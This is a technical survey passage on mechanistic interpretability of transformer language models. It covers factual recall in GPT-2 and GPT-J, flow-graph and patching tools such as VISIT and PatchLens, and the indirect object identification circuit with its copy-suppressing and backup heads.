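We can test whether a head's attention to a word matters by blocking that attention. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) does this for GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, a 28-layer model with 6 billion parameters, using about 1,200 CounterFact prompts for each. As in the VISIT experiments, it uses only prompts that the model answers correctly. In the prompt "Beats Music is owned by", whose answer is "Apple", "Beats Music" is the *subject* and the other words express the *relation*.

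They blocked attention from the last position to the subject by setting the attention score to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes the weight zero. They did this in all heads for several consecutive layers at a time, nine in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J, and measured the change in the answer's probability. Blocking the subject in the middle and upper layers cut the probability by up to 60%. Blocking the other words cut it by 35 to 45%, with the largest effect in earlier layers. This order held whether the subject or the relation came first in the sentence. So the last position seems to receive information about the relation before it retrieves the answer from the subject.

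Attention weights must sum to one, so a head that cannot attend to the subject gives more weight to the remaining tokens, and some of the damage from the intervention may come from what it reads from them. Information about the subject can also leak through other tokens, which may have copied it in earlier layers. Geva and colleagues blocked attention in several layers at once to reduce this leakage.

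They then projected the attention blocks' outputs onto the vocabulary. They call it an *extraction* when the top token of a block's attention output at the last position is the model's final answer. In GPT-2 XL this happened in at least one layer for 68.2% of the prompts, compared with 31.3% for MLP outputs. The next table shows how the extraction rate for attention changes when the last position can attend to only some tokens.

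| Tokens the last position can attend to | Prompts with an extraction |
|---|---|
| All | 68.2% |
| Last subject token and itself | 44.4% |
| Subject only | 31.5% |
| All except the subject | 30.2% |
| First token only | 0% |

The last row fits the argument that the first token's memory values cannot hold the answer to a question that comes later. The other rows show that the subject matters a good deal. However, extraction is itself measured with the lens, so the rates show how often the answer is at the top of a projected attention output, but not how often the model would fail without that output.

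In their overlap experiments, Katz and Belinkov follow the memory value from "Japan" to the head and on to "Tokyo", but they don't show how the Japanese concepts got into the memory value. Geva and colleagues examined this earlier step. They projected the hidden state at the subject's last token and measured the share of its top 50 words, leaving out common words, that occur in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. This share rose through the layers to nearly 50%. For "Iron Man", the list at layer 40 includes "Marvel", "Avenger", "armor" and "Stark". The raw embeddings score much lower, averaging 4.1% for the mean of the subject's token vectors and 19.3% for the best single token.

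They zeroed the outputs of ten consecutive sub-blocks at that position to find the source of these words. Removing the early MLPs lowered the share by about 88% on average, while removing attention lowered it by less than 30%. Since the measure relies on the lens, which works badly in early layers, part of the rise with depth could come from the lens itself. But that would not explain why removing MLPs lowers the share so much more than removing attention when both are measured at the same layer.

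Whenever an extraction occurred, the answer ranked first in the attention output by definition, but its average rank in the subject's own hidden state was about 1,000. The heads' matrices therefore have to pick it out from among many other words related to the subject. When Geva and colleagues gave the attention blocks the subject's hidden states from earlier layers, extractions fell by up to half, so the selection depends on the words that the MLPs have added.

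To see whether the heads' weights contain the facts, they looked for heads whose OV table has the answer among the ten highest entries in a subject token's row. They found such a head for 30.2% of the extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J. In GPT-2 XL, these mappings were spread over 150 heads, mostly in layers 24 to 45, and some heads held hundreds. One reason they found no such head for the other extractions may be that the tables start from raw embeddings, without anything the MLPs have added.

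Elhelo and Geva's ablations are better evidence that such heads matter for the model's answers. Their method also identified the "Capital" heads that Merullo and colleagues had found in GPT-2 medium while studying which heads the model uses for particular tasks. The method also works for subjects of several tokens, like "Beats Music", although its tables have rows only for single tokens. In 53 of 64 combinations of model and relation, the table scores predicted the heads' outputs about as well for these subjects as for single-token ones, or better. In the rest, the correlation was at least 0.63.

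A head that writes a capital may have copied the name from the prompt rather than retrieved it from the weights. *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (2023) studied prompts that supply a different capital from the one the model has memorised. It used each head's contribution to the final scores to test which capital the head promotes in GPT-2 XL and two Pythia models. The larger models tended to give the memorised answer. Copying is impossible in the Tokyo example because the prompt doesn't contain the answer.

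### Other models and redundant routes

The roles of MLPs and attention in factual recall may differ outside the GPT family. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) blocked the outputs of either the MLPs or attention in several model families. In Qwen-based models, early attention layers contributed more than the MLPs to recall at the last subject token. The paper also argues that an earlier method of measuring the MLPs' contribution did not fully suppress the influence of attention.

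Observational and causal methods can also identify different components. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) tests models on finding the IP address that belongs to a hostname in the prompt. The researchers selected attention heads by ablation and activation patching, then ranked neurons within those heads both by how informative their activity is about the answer and by the effect of removing them. The two rankings agreed on the most important neuron in only one of five models. The correlational ranking did not use vocabulary projection, but an overlap score is also a correlation, so it may pick out the wrong component in the same way.

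A model may also have more than one route to the same fact. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) looked for the smallest set of layers that must process the subject. They studied Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B with prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", whose answer is "German".

They first look for the earliest layer at which the subject's hidden state needs no further processing for the model to answer "German". To test a layer, they copy the hidden state from that layer to all later ones and check whether the answer stays the same. They then try to skip layers before that point. They run the model on "The mother tongue of Bill Gates is", which gives "English", then feed Merkel's embedding straight into a later layer and fill the skipped layers with the hidden states for Gates. If the answer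 is still "German", the skipped layers were not needed. They take the longest jump that works and repeat from there. In the paper's illustration, the embedding can jump to layer 4 but not to layer 5, and the output of layer 4 can then go straight to layer 8.

For most facts, the subject was ready in the early to middle layers, as other studies had found. But it had to pass through more than one layer, and often through non-adjacent ones. When Hochman and colleagues let the search continue past the layer where the subject is normally ready, they found at least one alternative set of layers for most facts. These alternatives were longer and deeper than the route the model uses without intervention.

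The selected layers may not be enough for the model to recall the fact from scratch. The hidden states for Gates still encode that the subject is a person, and the relation tokens still indicate that the answer is a language, so the procedure finds only the layers that distinguish Merkel from Gates. This limitation matters less for the finding that alternative routes exist, since the procedure treats all routes the same way.

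If GPT-2 has similar redundancy, removing a single component will often make it seem less important than it is, because another can take over. In the Tokyo example, the model might still answer "Tokyo" without the attention block that raises the word's probability to 25%, especially if neighbouring blocks promote the same words. Testing this would require removing the block and checking the readings of later blocks to see whether they compensate.

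## Drawing a forward pass as a flow graph

The drawing of the Tokyo example comes from VISIT, the tool Katz and Belinkov released with their paper. VISIT runs a GPT model once on a prompt, records the input and output of every matrix multiplication at the last token, and draws these vectors as a left-to-right graph with a word on each. General tools for drawing neural networks show which matrices are connected, but not the values that pass between them.

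### Nodes, edges and pruning

An attention block starts with a node for the hidden state that enters it and another for the same vector after layer norm. The next node stands for the query, key and value computed from the normalised vector. The graph then splits into heads. Each head has a node for its query, with an edge to the key of every token so far. Each key has an edge to the same token's memory value, which has an edge to the head's result. For example, a path could run from the query of "of", through the key and memory value of "Japan", to a head's result that decodes to Japanese concepts.

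Concatenating the heads' results gives a vector whose entries are the coefficients for the rows of $W_O$. Each row is a node with an edge to the block's output. The last node is the residual stream after the addition, which also has an edge from the block's input. In the MLP part of the graph, the normalised hidden state connects to each neuron's column in the first matrix, each column connects to the same neuron's row in the second matrix, and the rows connect to the MLP's output.

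Every edge has a score, which sets the width of its line. When the model multiplies a vector by a coefficient, the score is that coefficient, which is the attention score for a memory value or the activation for an MLP neuron. When the model adds a vector to a sum, the score is the vector's length.

A node's label is the top token of its projection. The user can also choose a *target* token, preferably the model's answer, and VISIT then colours each node by the target's rank in its projection. Hovering over a node shows the target's rank and probability, and more of the top tokens. Where the model adds vectors, the line widths show each vector's length, which the logit lens discards.

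In the smallest GPT-2, the two MLP matrices and $W_O$ alone would add 6,912 nodes per block, or about 83,000 over 12 blocks. VISIT therefore keeps only the highest-scoring edges at each step and drops any node left without an edge. It draws the query and result of every head, but only the keys and memory values with the highest attention scores, the rows of $W_O$ with the largest positive or negative coefficients, and the MLP neurons with the highest and lowest activations. This choice is based partly on the overlap experiments, in which only a few heads and memory values shared words with the output. Users can show more neurons, pick particular ones, or limit the graph to a few blocks.

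VISIT supports GPT-J and all four sizes of GPT-2, and users can adapt it to similar models through configuration files. GPT-2 medium runs on a personal computer without a graphics processor. VISIT produces an interactive plot that users can save as a web page.

### "Buenos Aires is the capital of"

Katz and Belinkov use this prompt, which the smallest GPT-2 correctly completes with "Argentina", to show how to read a graph. The lens gives "Argentina" a probability of less than 1% at the attention input of block 8 and around 63% at the block's output.

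To find the source of the increase, they look for the head with the thickest line, which is head 11, and its top token is "Argentina". The memory value with the highest attention score in this head comes from the token "Aires". Its top four tokens, "Aires", "Argentine", "Argent" and "Argentina", overlap heavily with those of the head and the attention output. The graph suggests that head 11 attends to "Aires", retrieves a vector that already points towards Argentina, and adds it to the residual stream.

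The odds of "Argentina" rose at least 168-fold, from less than 1:99 to about 63:37. Some of this increase may be due to the MLP. Katz and Belinkov hid the MLP's nodes to focus on attention, but they describe the 63% as a reading of the output of the whole block, which includes the MLP. Reading the graph's node for the residual stream between attention and the MLP would separate their effects.

The graph also doesn't show how "Argentina" got into the memory value. It covers only the computation at the last token, and earlier tokens appear only as stored keys and values. The early MLPs may have written "Argentina" into the hidden state of "Aires", as the experiments on GPT-2 XL in the previous section suggest. Or the head's OV product may turn "Aires" into "Argentina" by itself. Distinguishing between these explanations would require the hidden states at "Aires", which the graph omits.

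Katz and Belinkov call the components they found the primary elements that shape the immediate prediction, though not the only ones responsible for it. Showing that they are primary still requires an intervention, such as blocking head 11's attention to "Aires" and checking whether GPT-2 still predicts "Argentina".

### Does a strong activation mean a strong influence?

VISIT prunes its graphs on the assumption that the most active neurons determine the prediction. Katz and Belinkov say that their examples support this, but that they can't rule out a role for less active neurons. They warn that a graph without those neurons "might give misleading conclusions".

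An MLP neuron contributes its output vector multiplied by its activation. Ranking neurons by activation therefore ignores the length of that vector, just as ranking memory values by attention score ignores the lengths of those values.

GPT-2's activation function never returns less than about −0.17, but it has no upper limit. The neurons at the negative end of the MLP graph may therefore have far less influence than those at the positive end.

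The length of a head's output can also be a poor guide to its effect. Suppose that a head in the toy model adds $(5, 5, 5)$ to the hidden state $(3, 1, -1)$. The sum is $(8, 6, 4)$, which becomes $(2, 0, -2)$ after centring, the same as the hidden state would without the head's output. Every part of GPT-2 that reads the residual stream centres it first, so this head would have no effect. But its output has a length of 8.7, compared with 3.3 for the hidden state, so VISIT would give it a thick line.

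Many weak neurons can also outweigh a few strong ones. Suppose a graph of the smallest GPT-2 shows ten neurons from one MLP, each raising the score of "Argentina" by 0.5 points. If the other 3,062 neurons each lower it by 0.002 points on average, the MLP as a whole lowers the score by about 1.1 points, although every neuron in the graph raises it. A user can catch this particular error by comparing the residual stream's readings before and after the MLP.

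Katz and Belinkov check the graph mainly by comparing it with a circuit for copying names that other researchers had found through interventions, and the two agree. They don't report a direct test of the pruning, which would replace every component outside the graph with its average and check whether the model still gives the same answer.

### Scoring an edge by its share of a sum

The line widths in VISIT are hard to compare because attention scores, activations and lengths have different scales. *Information Flow Routes* (Ferrando and Voita, 2024) puts all edges on one scale. Its nodes are the hidden states of every token, not only the last, after each attention block and each MLP. Each node is a sum of vectors. After an MLP, these are the previous hidden state and the MLP's output. After an attention block, they are the previous hidden state and a separate vector for what each head brings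 from each token.

For a sum $y = z_1 + \dots + z_m$, the importance of the term $z_j$ is

$$\mathrm{importance}(z_j, y) = \frac{c_j}{\sum_k c_k}, \qquad c_j = \max\big(\lVert y \rVert_1 - \lVert y - z_j \rVert_1,\; 0\big)$$

Here $\lVert \cdot \rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's coordinates, and $c_j$ is how much this norm of the total decreases when $z_j$ is subtracted from the total.

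The method starts at the last token's final hidden state and keeps the incoming edges whose importance exceeds a threshold, between 1% and 4% in the paper's examples. It repeats this for the nodes those edges come from, until it reaches the input. The remaining edges are the *information flow routes*. Attention edges use the full vector that a head brings from a token, so they reflect the length of the memory value as well as the attention score.

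*InTraVisTo* (Brunello, Rigamonti and colleagues, 2025) also traces the prediction down from the top, but scores each edge by vector length. If an attention block or MLP adds $\delta$ to the residual stream $x$, its share is $\lVert\delta\rVert / (\lVert\delta\rVert + \lVert x\rVert)$. The tool draws these shares as a Sankey diagram, in which wider bands show larger flows.

These rules can give very different pictures of the same step. In the toy model, if the residual stream is $(3, 0, -3)$ and an attention block adds $(0, 1, 2)$, the result is $(3, 1, -1)$.

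| Measure | Residual stream | Attention output |
|---|---|---|
| Length, as in VISIT | 4.24 | 2.24 |
| Share of lengths, as in InTraVisTo | 65% | 35% |
| Importance in information flow routes | 100% | 0% |
| Contribution to the score of "Tokyo" | 3.67 | −1.22 |

The attention output has an importance of zero because subtracting it would make the vector larger. A component that mostly cancels what is already in the residual stream can therefore be missing from the routes even though it changes the scores. Length-based measures keep such a component but don't show whether it raises or lowers the score of "Tokyo". Only the measure in the last row depends on the target token.

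InTraVisTo divides the attention block's share among the source tokens by their attention scores, averaged over all heads, so the diagram doesn't show which head was responsible. It probably also exaggerates the contribution of the first token, since many heads give that token much of their attention regardless of its content.

### How well do the routes match circuits found by patching?

Ferrando and Voita compared their routes with circuits that other researchers had found by activation patching in the smallest GPT-2. One task uses prompts like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where the model should continue with a number above 32. The attention heads in the patching circuit were among the most important in the routes, but the routes also contained many others.

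The original study of this task used prompts with a starting year ending in "01" as a contrast. In the routes, the same heads were important for these prompts as for the original ones. They became less important only when the starting year ended in "00". Ferrando and Voita take this as evidence that patching is fragile, because its results depend on the contrast the researcher picks. Another explanation is that the two methods measure different things. A head can be equally important on two prompts but write different numbers, and patching detects that difference.

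Finding the routes for 50 prompts about names took 5 seconds, compared with 8 minutes for an automated patching method, and required no contrasting prompts. But the comparison with patching shows only that both methods pick out some of the same heads. The paper's main text has no experiment that removes everything outside a route to test whether the prediction stays the same.

*The Same But Different* (2024), a study of multilingual models, used both information flow routes and patching. The two methods led to consistent conclusions unless the paper states otherwise, though information flow routes tended to give larger circuits with more generic components. This makes sense because a head that always attends to the previous token is part of the computation on every prompt, but patching between two similar prompts cancels it out.

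The routes can reveal patterns that no one was looking for. In Llama 2 7B, the hidden state at the first period of a text passed through most layers almost unchanged, and the period played the same role for later tokens as the marker that opens a text. This happened even in "St. Thomas", where the period doesn't end a sentence.

*LM Transparency Tool* (Tufanov, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) displays the routes interactively. Clicking a hidden state shows its top tokens, and clicking an attention edge shows which heads account for it. The user can also see which tokens each head or MLP neuron promotes and suppresses. The tool lists MLP neurons by their contribution at that step, not by activation alone, which avoids one of VISIT's problems. It supports GPT-2, OPT and Llama 2, and its developers tested it with models of up to 30 billion parameters.

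### Changing a node and running the model again

VISIT and the LM Transparency Tool display a run without letting the user change it. *LM-Debugger* (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022) had already combined vocabulary readings with interventions. It shows a table instead of a graph, listing each layer's top tokens before and after the MLP and its ten most active neurons. It leaves out attention. The user can switch a neuron off by setting its activation to zero, or on by setting it to the highest activation in that layer. The user can also search for neurons by the words they promote.

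In one example, GPT-2's top answers to the prompt "My wife is working as a" were "nurse", "teacher" and "waitress". Geva and colleagues searched for "software", "developer" and "engineer" and found two suitable neurons. With both switched on, the top answers were "software", "programmer", "consultant" and "developer". They also steered the sentiment of restaurant reviews, using five or six neurons for each direction. They consider the effect clear in all their examples, but one review meant to be negative continued with "too far for us to get lost", which isn't clearly negative.

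These experiments show that forcing the neurons to be active promotes the words in their lists, but not why GPT-2 first output "nurse". To find that out, one would have to switch off the neurons that were active on the original prompt. LM-Debugger allows this, but the paper's examples only switch neurons on.

InTraVisTo lets the user exchange one token for another inside a hidden state. With $e_{\text{old}}$ and $e_{\text{new}}$ for the tokens' vectors, scaled to length 1, the new hidden state is

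$$h' = h + (h \cdot e_{\text{old}})\,(e_{\text{new}} - e_{\text{old}})$$

This removes the part of $h$ that lies along the old token's vector and adds the same amount of the new token's vector. Brunello and colleagues used it to study an error by Mistral 7B, which reversed 13843234 as 43234381 instead of 43234831. The reading of an MLP output near layer 29 contained the correct "8", but this MLP had 1.7% of the flow, while the other components at that layer each had at least 1.8%. They suggest that the model computed the right digit but failed to pass it on.

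Replacing "3" with "8" in the hidden state made the model write "8" in the right place, though it then added an extra "3" at the end of the number. This is weak evidence for the explanation. Replacing "3" with "7" might have made the model write "7" just as easily, and a difference of 0.1 percentage points in flow is too small to explain an error by itself. Removing the MLP's output on prompts the model gets right would better test whether the MLP supplies the digit.

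*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) shows lens readings in a grid, with a row for each token and a column for each layer, and uses the same grid for interventions. Dragging a cell from one prompt's grid onto another's copies the whole hidden state. In Llama 3.1 70B, the layer-20 state at "Tower" in "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" has "France" as its top token and "Paris" as its third. When the user drags this state onto the last token of "Colosseum" in the matching prompt, the answer changes from "Rome" to "Paris".

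Lincroft and colleagues say such a patch shows that the output depended on the tokens in the cell. But the patch copies the entire vector, including everything that doesn't appear among its top tokens. The result shows that the hidden state carries the relevant information, but not that the part decoding to "France" and "Paris" is responsible. Swapping only the word directions, as in the "spider" and "ant" experiment with the Jacobian lens, would come closer to testing that.

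### Learned features as nodes

All of these tools use vectors that the original model computes. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic instead trained a more readable substitute for the model's MLPs, called a *cross-layer transcoder*. It approximates the MLPs' outputs with *features*, learned units of which only a few are active at a time. A feature's output can go to several later layers. The researchers then drew *attribution graphs* of how these features affect each other in an 18-layer language model.

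The nodes of an attribution graph are the active features, the input tokens, the possible output tokens and *error nodes*, which stand for whatever the substitute doesn't reproduce. An edge measures the direct effect of one node on another. The attention scores stay fixed at their values from the original run, which makes the effects between features linear. An effect has a sign, unlike a length, so the graph shows whether a feature raises or lowers the score of "Argentina". But because the attention scores are fixed, the graph can't show why a head attended to "Aires".

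The drawback is that the graph describes a substitute for the original model. According to a third-party summary, Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing*, the replacement model with the largest transcoder had the same top token as the original on 50% of prompts. Error nodes make up the difference on a particular prompt, but if they have large effects, the graph leaves much of the computation unexplained. Users can test a graph with *circuit-tracer*, an open library that lets them set features to any value and see how the original model's output changes.

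The table compares the tools by what they draw and what a user can change.

| Tool | Nodes | Edge scores | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| VISIT | Vectors and neurons at the last token | Attention score, activation or length | None |
| LM-Debugger | Hidden states and MLP neurons, in a table | No edges; ranks neurons by activation | Switch neurons on or off |
| LM Transparency Tool | Hidden states of all tokens | Closeness to the sum | None described |
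| InTraVisTo | Hidden states and sub-block outputs of all tokens | Share of lengths, or similarity of readings | Exchange a token or replace a vector |
| circuit-tracer | Learned features, tokens and errors | Direct effect, with sign | Set a feature's activation |
| PatchLens | Hidden states of all tokens | No edge scores | Copy a hidden state from another prompt |

### Do people understand more with these tools?

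The papers on VISIT, LM-Debugger, the LM Transparency Tool and InTraVisTo rely on worked examples and describe no user study. Lincroft and colleagues tested PatchLens in a study of 61 people with no formal background in AI. They randomly assigned 32 to PatchLens and 29 to *Transformer Explainer* (2024), a teaching tool that runs GPT-2 in the browser and draws the flow of data through one block and one head at a time. It explains the architecture but has no activation patching.

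Afterwards, PatchLens users answered 7.44 of 13 questions correctly on average, compared with 8.66 for Transformer Explainer users. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 2.78 fewer correct answers for PatchLens users to 0.34 more, so it's unclear which tool taught more, but a large advantage for PatchLens is unlikely. One question used the term "weights", which the PatchLens lessons don't introduce. Without that question, the gap shrinks to 0.91 of 12 questions.

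PatchLens users were much more likely to try their own ideas. Twenty-one of the 32 wrote at least one prompt from scratch, compared with one of the 29 Transformer Explainer users. This may be partly because Transformer Explainer opens with a working example, whereas PatchLens shows nothing until the user runs a prompt. PatchLens users also reported slightly lower mental demand (a median of 7 versus 8 on a 0–10 scale).

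PatchLens users rated their understanding higher than their test results justified on six of nine topics, compared with one topic for Transformer Explainer users. The researchers did not test these differences statistically, but the results fit the worry that readable words make people overconfident about what a lens reading shows.

The test questions covered general facts about language models, such as that a model produces text one token at a time. They did not measure whether people reach correct conclusions from a drawing. A more useful experiment for researchers would ask participants to use a flow graph to identify the components behind a model's answer, then remove those components and see whether the answer changes.

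### Availability

VISIT, LM-Debugger, the LM Transparency Tool and InTraVisTo all have published code, and all but VISIT were also announced with an online demo. Anthropic released its library on 29 May 2025, with a web interface hosted by Neuronpedia, according to its *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025). Lincroft and colleagues describe PatchLens as publicly available in 2026, so it has the most recent evidence of being in use. For the other tools, these publications show that the code was released, but not whether anyone still maintains it.

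PatchLens runs its models on a remote service, the National Deep Inference Fabric. This lets it offer Llama 3.1 405B in a browser, but the tool stops working if the service does. VISIT runs locally, and a graph saved as a web page remains readable without the model.

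## Indirect object identification: the flow graph compared with ablation

Katz and Belinkov checked their flow graph on a prompt for which other researchers had already identified the *circuit*, the set of components that produces the answer. The prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the smallest GPT-2 completes it with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) call this task *indirect object identification*. "Mary" is the indirect object and "John" is the subject.

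Wang and colleagues built their prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. They measured the *logit difference*, the indirect object's score minus the subject's. Over 100,000 prompts it averaged 3.56, and the indirect object scored higher than the subject 99.3% of the time. Outscoring one other name is easier than ranking first in the whole vocabulary, and the indirect object's average probability was only 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% accuracy for the same model, presumably because it counts an answer as correct only if it is the model's top token.

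### Tracing the answer back through the heads

To find the heads that write the answer, Wang and colleagues used *path patching*, a form of activation patching that changes a head's effect along one route and leaves its other routes unchanged. They ran the model on the original prompt but took one head's contribution to the final scores from a prompt with three unrelated names. The contribution could pass through MLPs but not through other attention heads.

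Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (the layer and head numbers, counted from zero) sharply reduced the logit difference. Wang and colleagues call these *name mover heads*. At the last token, "to", these heads give the indirect object an average of 59% of their attention and copy it to the output. To check the copying, the researchers multiplied a name's hidden state after the first MLP by each head's OV product and decoded the result. For the name mover heads, the name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

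Patching heads 10.7 and 11.10 increased the logit difference, so these heads normally work against the right answer. These *negative name mover heads* also attend to names, but they lower the score of the name they attend to. When the researchers reversed the sign of the OV product, the heads scored 98% on the copying test. Elhelo and Geva look for such heads in the weights by taking the lowest entries in each row of the head's table instead of the highest. The patching results show that the negative heads suppress the correct name, as *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) describes. *ObserverBench* (2026) incorrectly describes them as suppressing the competing name.

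The name movers attend to "Mary" rather than "John" because of four *S-inhibition heads* in layers 7 and 8. These heads attend from the last token to the second "John" and change the name movers' queries so that they attend less to that name. They pass on both the name and the position of the first "John", and the position has the larger effect. The position signal comes from heads that detect the repetition at the second "John". When Wang and colleagues replaced those heads' outputs with outputs from prompts with a different position signal, the logit difference fell by at least 88% of the drop caused by patching the S-inhibition heads. Changing the repeated name but keeping its position caused less than 8% of that drop.

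### How much the circuit explains

The complete circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. To test it, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with that head's average output over prompts containing three unrelated names. The logit difference stayed within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56, so the circuit retains 87% of the performance. They left all the MLPs intact. The model can't do the task without the MLPs after the first layer, so the 26 heads are not a complete explanation.

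A smaller circuit, without the negative heads and some others, came within 0.1 of the full model. Leaving out heads that hurt the answer can make up for leaving out heads that help, so Wang and colleagues added a harder test. With $F$ for the average logit difference, $M$ for the model and $C$ for the circuit, they removed the same set of heads $K$ from both and computed

$$\text{incompleteness} = \big|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)\big|$$

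The difference was small for random sets and for whole classes of heads. But a search for the worst sets found differences of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the original logit difference. These sets usually mixed heads from several classes, and Wang and colleagues did not find an interpretation for them.

The circuit did help them predict a failure. Since the model finds the answer by detecting which name appears twice, mentioning Mary a second time should cause errors. When they inserted a sentence about Mary having a good day, the model ranked "John" above "Mary" on 23% of these prompts, compared with 0.4% when the extra sentence was about John.

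### The same prompt in VISIT

Katz and Belinkov drew the attention block of layer 10, which contains the name mover 10.0 and the negative head 10.7. Layer 10 is the first layer whose attention input, after layer norm, has "Mary" as its top token. This fits Wang and colleagues' results, since two name movers in layer 9 have already written the name. In the graph, name movers are the heads with "Mary" among their top tokens. In the output of head 10.7, "Mary" ranks last in the vocabulary, and this output comes from the memory value of the token "Mary".

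A negative head is easy to overlook in such a graph because its label may be unrelated to the name the head suppresses. The head stands out only if the user has picked "Mary" as the target.

The attention block's output looks wrong because its top token is "John", with "Mary" second at a probability of around 2%. Yet after the model adds this output to the residual stream, the lens gives "Mary" almost 93%. The next table shows how this can happen, using invented scores for a vocabulary of three tokens. The attention output is much shorter than the residual stream, and the lens stretches it to full length (here by a factor of eight) before decoding it.

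| | Mary | John | them | Probability of "Mary" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | 9 | 6 | 5 | 94% |
| Attention output, as added | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | – |
| Attention output, as the lens reads it | 4 | 8 | 0 | 2% |
| Sum | 9.5 | 7 | 5 | 91% |

In the example, the attention output scores "John" half a point above "Mary", but the residual stream scores "Mary" three points above "John", so "Mary" is still well ahead after the two are added. The block slightly lowers the probability of "Mary". The readings of 2% and 93% don't show whether the real block does the same. Finding out would require comparing the 93% with the residual stream's reading just before the addition.

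"John" may rank first because heads 10.0 and 10.7 write "Mary" with opposite signs and partly cancel. Layer 10 also contains four of the eight *backup name mover heads* discussed below, and some of the backup heads copy the subject's name.

### What only the interventions could establish

The graph matches the last step of the circuit, in which heads write names at the final token. It leaves out the heads that detect the repetition, because they act at the second "John" and VISIT draws only the last token's computation. A graph of layers 7 and 8 would include the S-inhibition heads, but much of what they pass on is a position, which has no obvious word in the vocabulary. Path patching measured how much each head changes the logit difference over many prompts, while the graph shows ranks and lengths for one prompt.

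The agreement between the flow graph and ablation is some evidence that the readings are meaningful, since the two could have disagreed. But Katz and Belinkov already knew which heads to expect, so it doesn't show that someone could have discovered the circuit from the graph. They say the tool can't replace Wang and colleagues' experiments, though it might speed up similar research. A stronger test would have people use graphs to pick out the important heads for a task that no one has studied.

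Indirect object identification is no longer suitable for such a test, because an AI agent that reports the circuit's heads may be remembering them from the published work. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) quotes GPT-5 describing the circuit and listing heads from the paper, though GPT-5 credits the paper to Anthropic (Wang and his co-authors were at Redwood Research). The known circuit is more useful for checking algorithms that can't have memorized it. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a toolkit for circuit discovery, compares the heads found by six such algorithms with the published ones.

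### Copy suppression in head 10.7

Katz and Belinkov noticed that the key with the highest attention score in the negative head also decodes to "Mary". They guessed that the head works like an if statement, reducing "Mary" when the input already points to it very strongly. This might avoid a large penalty during training. A model's loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave that token. Raising "Mary" from 90% to 99% lowers the loss by only 0.1 if "Mary" is correct. If another name is correct, the same change raises the loss by 2.3, assuming that name keeps the same share of the remaining probability.

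*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) tested what head 10.7 does on ordinary text from OpenWebText, a replica of GPT-2's training data. In one example, earlier layers predict "love" as the next word after "All's fair in love and", because the word has already appeared. The head attends back to "love" and lowers its score, which leaves more probability for "war". The paper calls this behavior *copy suppression*.

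They first looked at the 5% of cases in which the head reduced the loss most. In 80% of a sample of these cases, a word from the text was among the top ten tokens in the lens reading of the head's input, the two tokens the head attended to most, and the ten tokens it suppressed most.

The weights show the same pattern. For 84.7% of the tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary, when the head attends to a token, that token is among the ten it suppresses most. To see what the head attends to, McDougall and colleagues replaced the current hidden state with a token's decoding vector, as if the model were predicting that token. For 95.7% of the vocabulary, the best match among all possible source tokens was the token itself. The match was much weaker when they represented the current token by the first MLP's output for it, as they did for the source tokens. So the head seems to attend to the token that the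 model is about to predict, not to repeats of the current one. The first result alone could not establish this, because GPT-2 decodes with its embedding vectors and the head might have been matching similar vectors.

To measure how much of the head's behaviour this explains, they removed everything else it does. They kept what the head brings from the 5% of source tokens that the lens ranked as the likeliest next tokens, and replaced the rest with averages. From each remaining vector, they kept only the part that lowers the score of the source token itself. They then compared the model's predictions with its original ones, using the KL divergence averaged over the text:

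$$\text{effect explained} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{copy suppression only}}}{D_{\text{head replaced by its average}}}$$

Copy suppression explained 76.9% of the head's effect. Restricting only what the head writes gave 81.1%, and restricting only where it attends gave 95.2%. On the 1% of cases where the head mattered most, copy suppression explained 88.1%.

This measure can overstate how much of the head's effect an ablation keeps. For small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the change in the scores, so an ablation that kept half of the head's effect on every score would count as explaining 75%. The test also leaves the head's attention weights for the retained tokens unchanged, so it doesn't show that predicting "love" makes the head attend to "love". When McDougall and colleagues restricted the query to decoding vectors as well, they recovered less of the effect.

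So the guess about an if statement was close, but the condition seems to involve more than a strong "Mary". *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) splits GPT-2's weight matrices into small components and examines the other negative head, 11.10, on a prompt of this kind. The query components that mattered most responded to prepositions and verbs, and they depended mainly on the output of S-inhibition head 8.6. The matching key component responded to names in general. The paper leaves many components unexplained.

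### Why would a model learn to suppress copies?

McDougall and colleagues found that removing the direct effect of head 10.7 turned GPT-2 from slightly overconfident into slightly underconfident. This fits the idea that the head hedges, but they point out that better calibration could be a side effect, since the head may have formed to correct earlier heads that copy too readily.

That explanation predicts that copying comes first in training. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) studied the same task in models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters, and found that they start copying the repeated name, which harms performance, before they develop heads that suppress it. Unlike GPT-2's negative heads, however, these heads help with the task, because they lower the score of "John".

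Suppression need not be a response to copying. In the small models studied in *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025), the suppressing head adjusts the result even though it works in parallel with the copying head and has no access to its output.

### Self-repair

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name mover heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads compensated. Such compensation after an ablation is called *self-repair*. The researchers selected the eight other heads with the largest direct effect after the removal and called them backup name mover heads.

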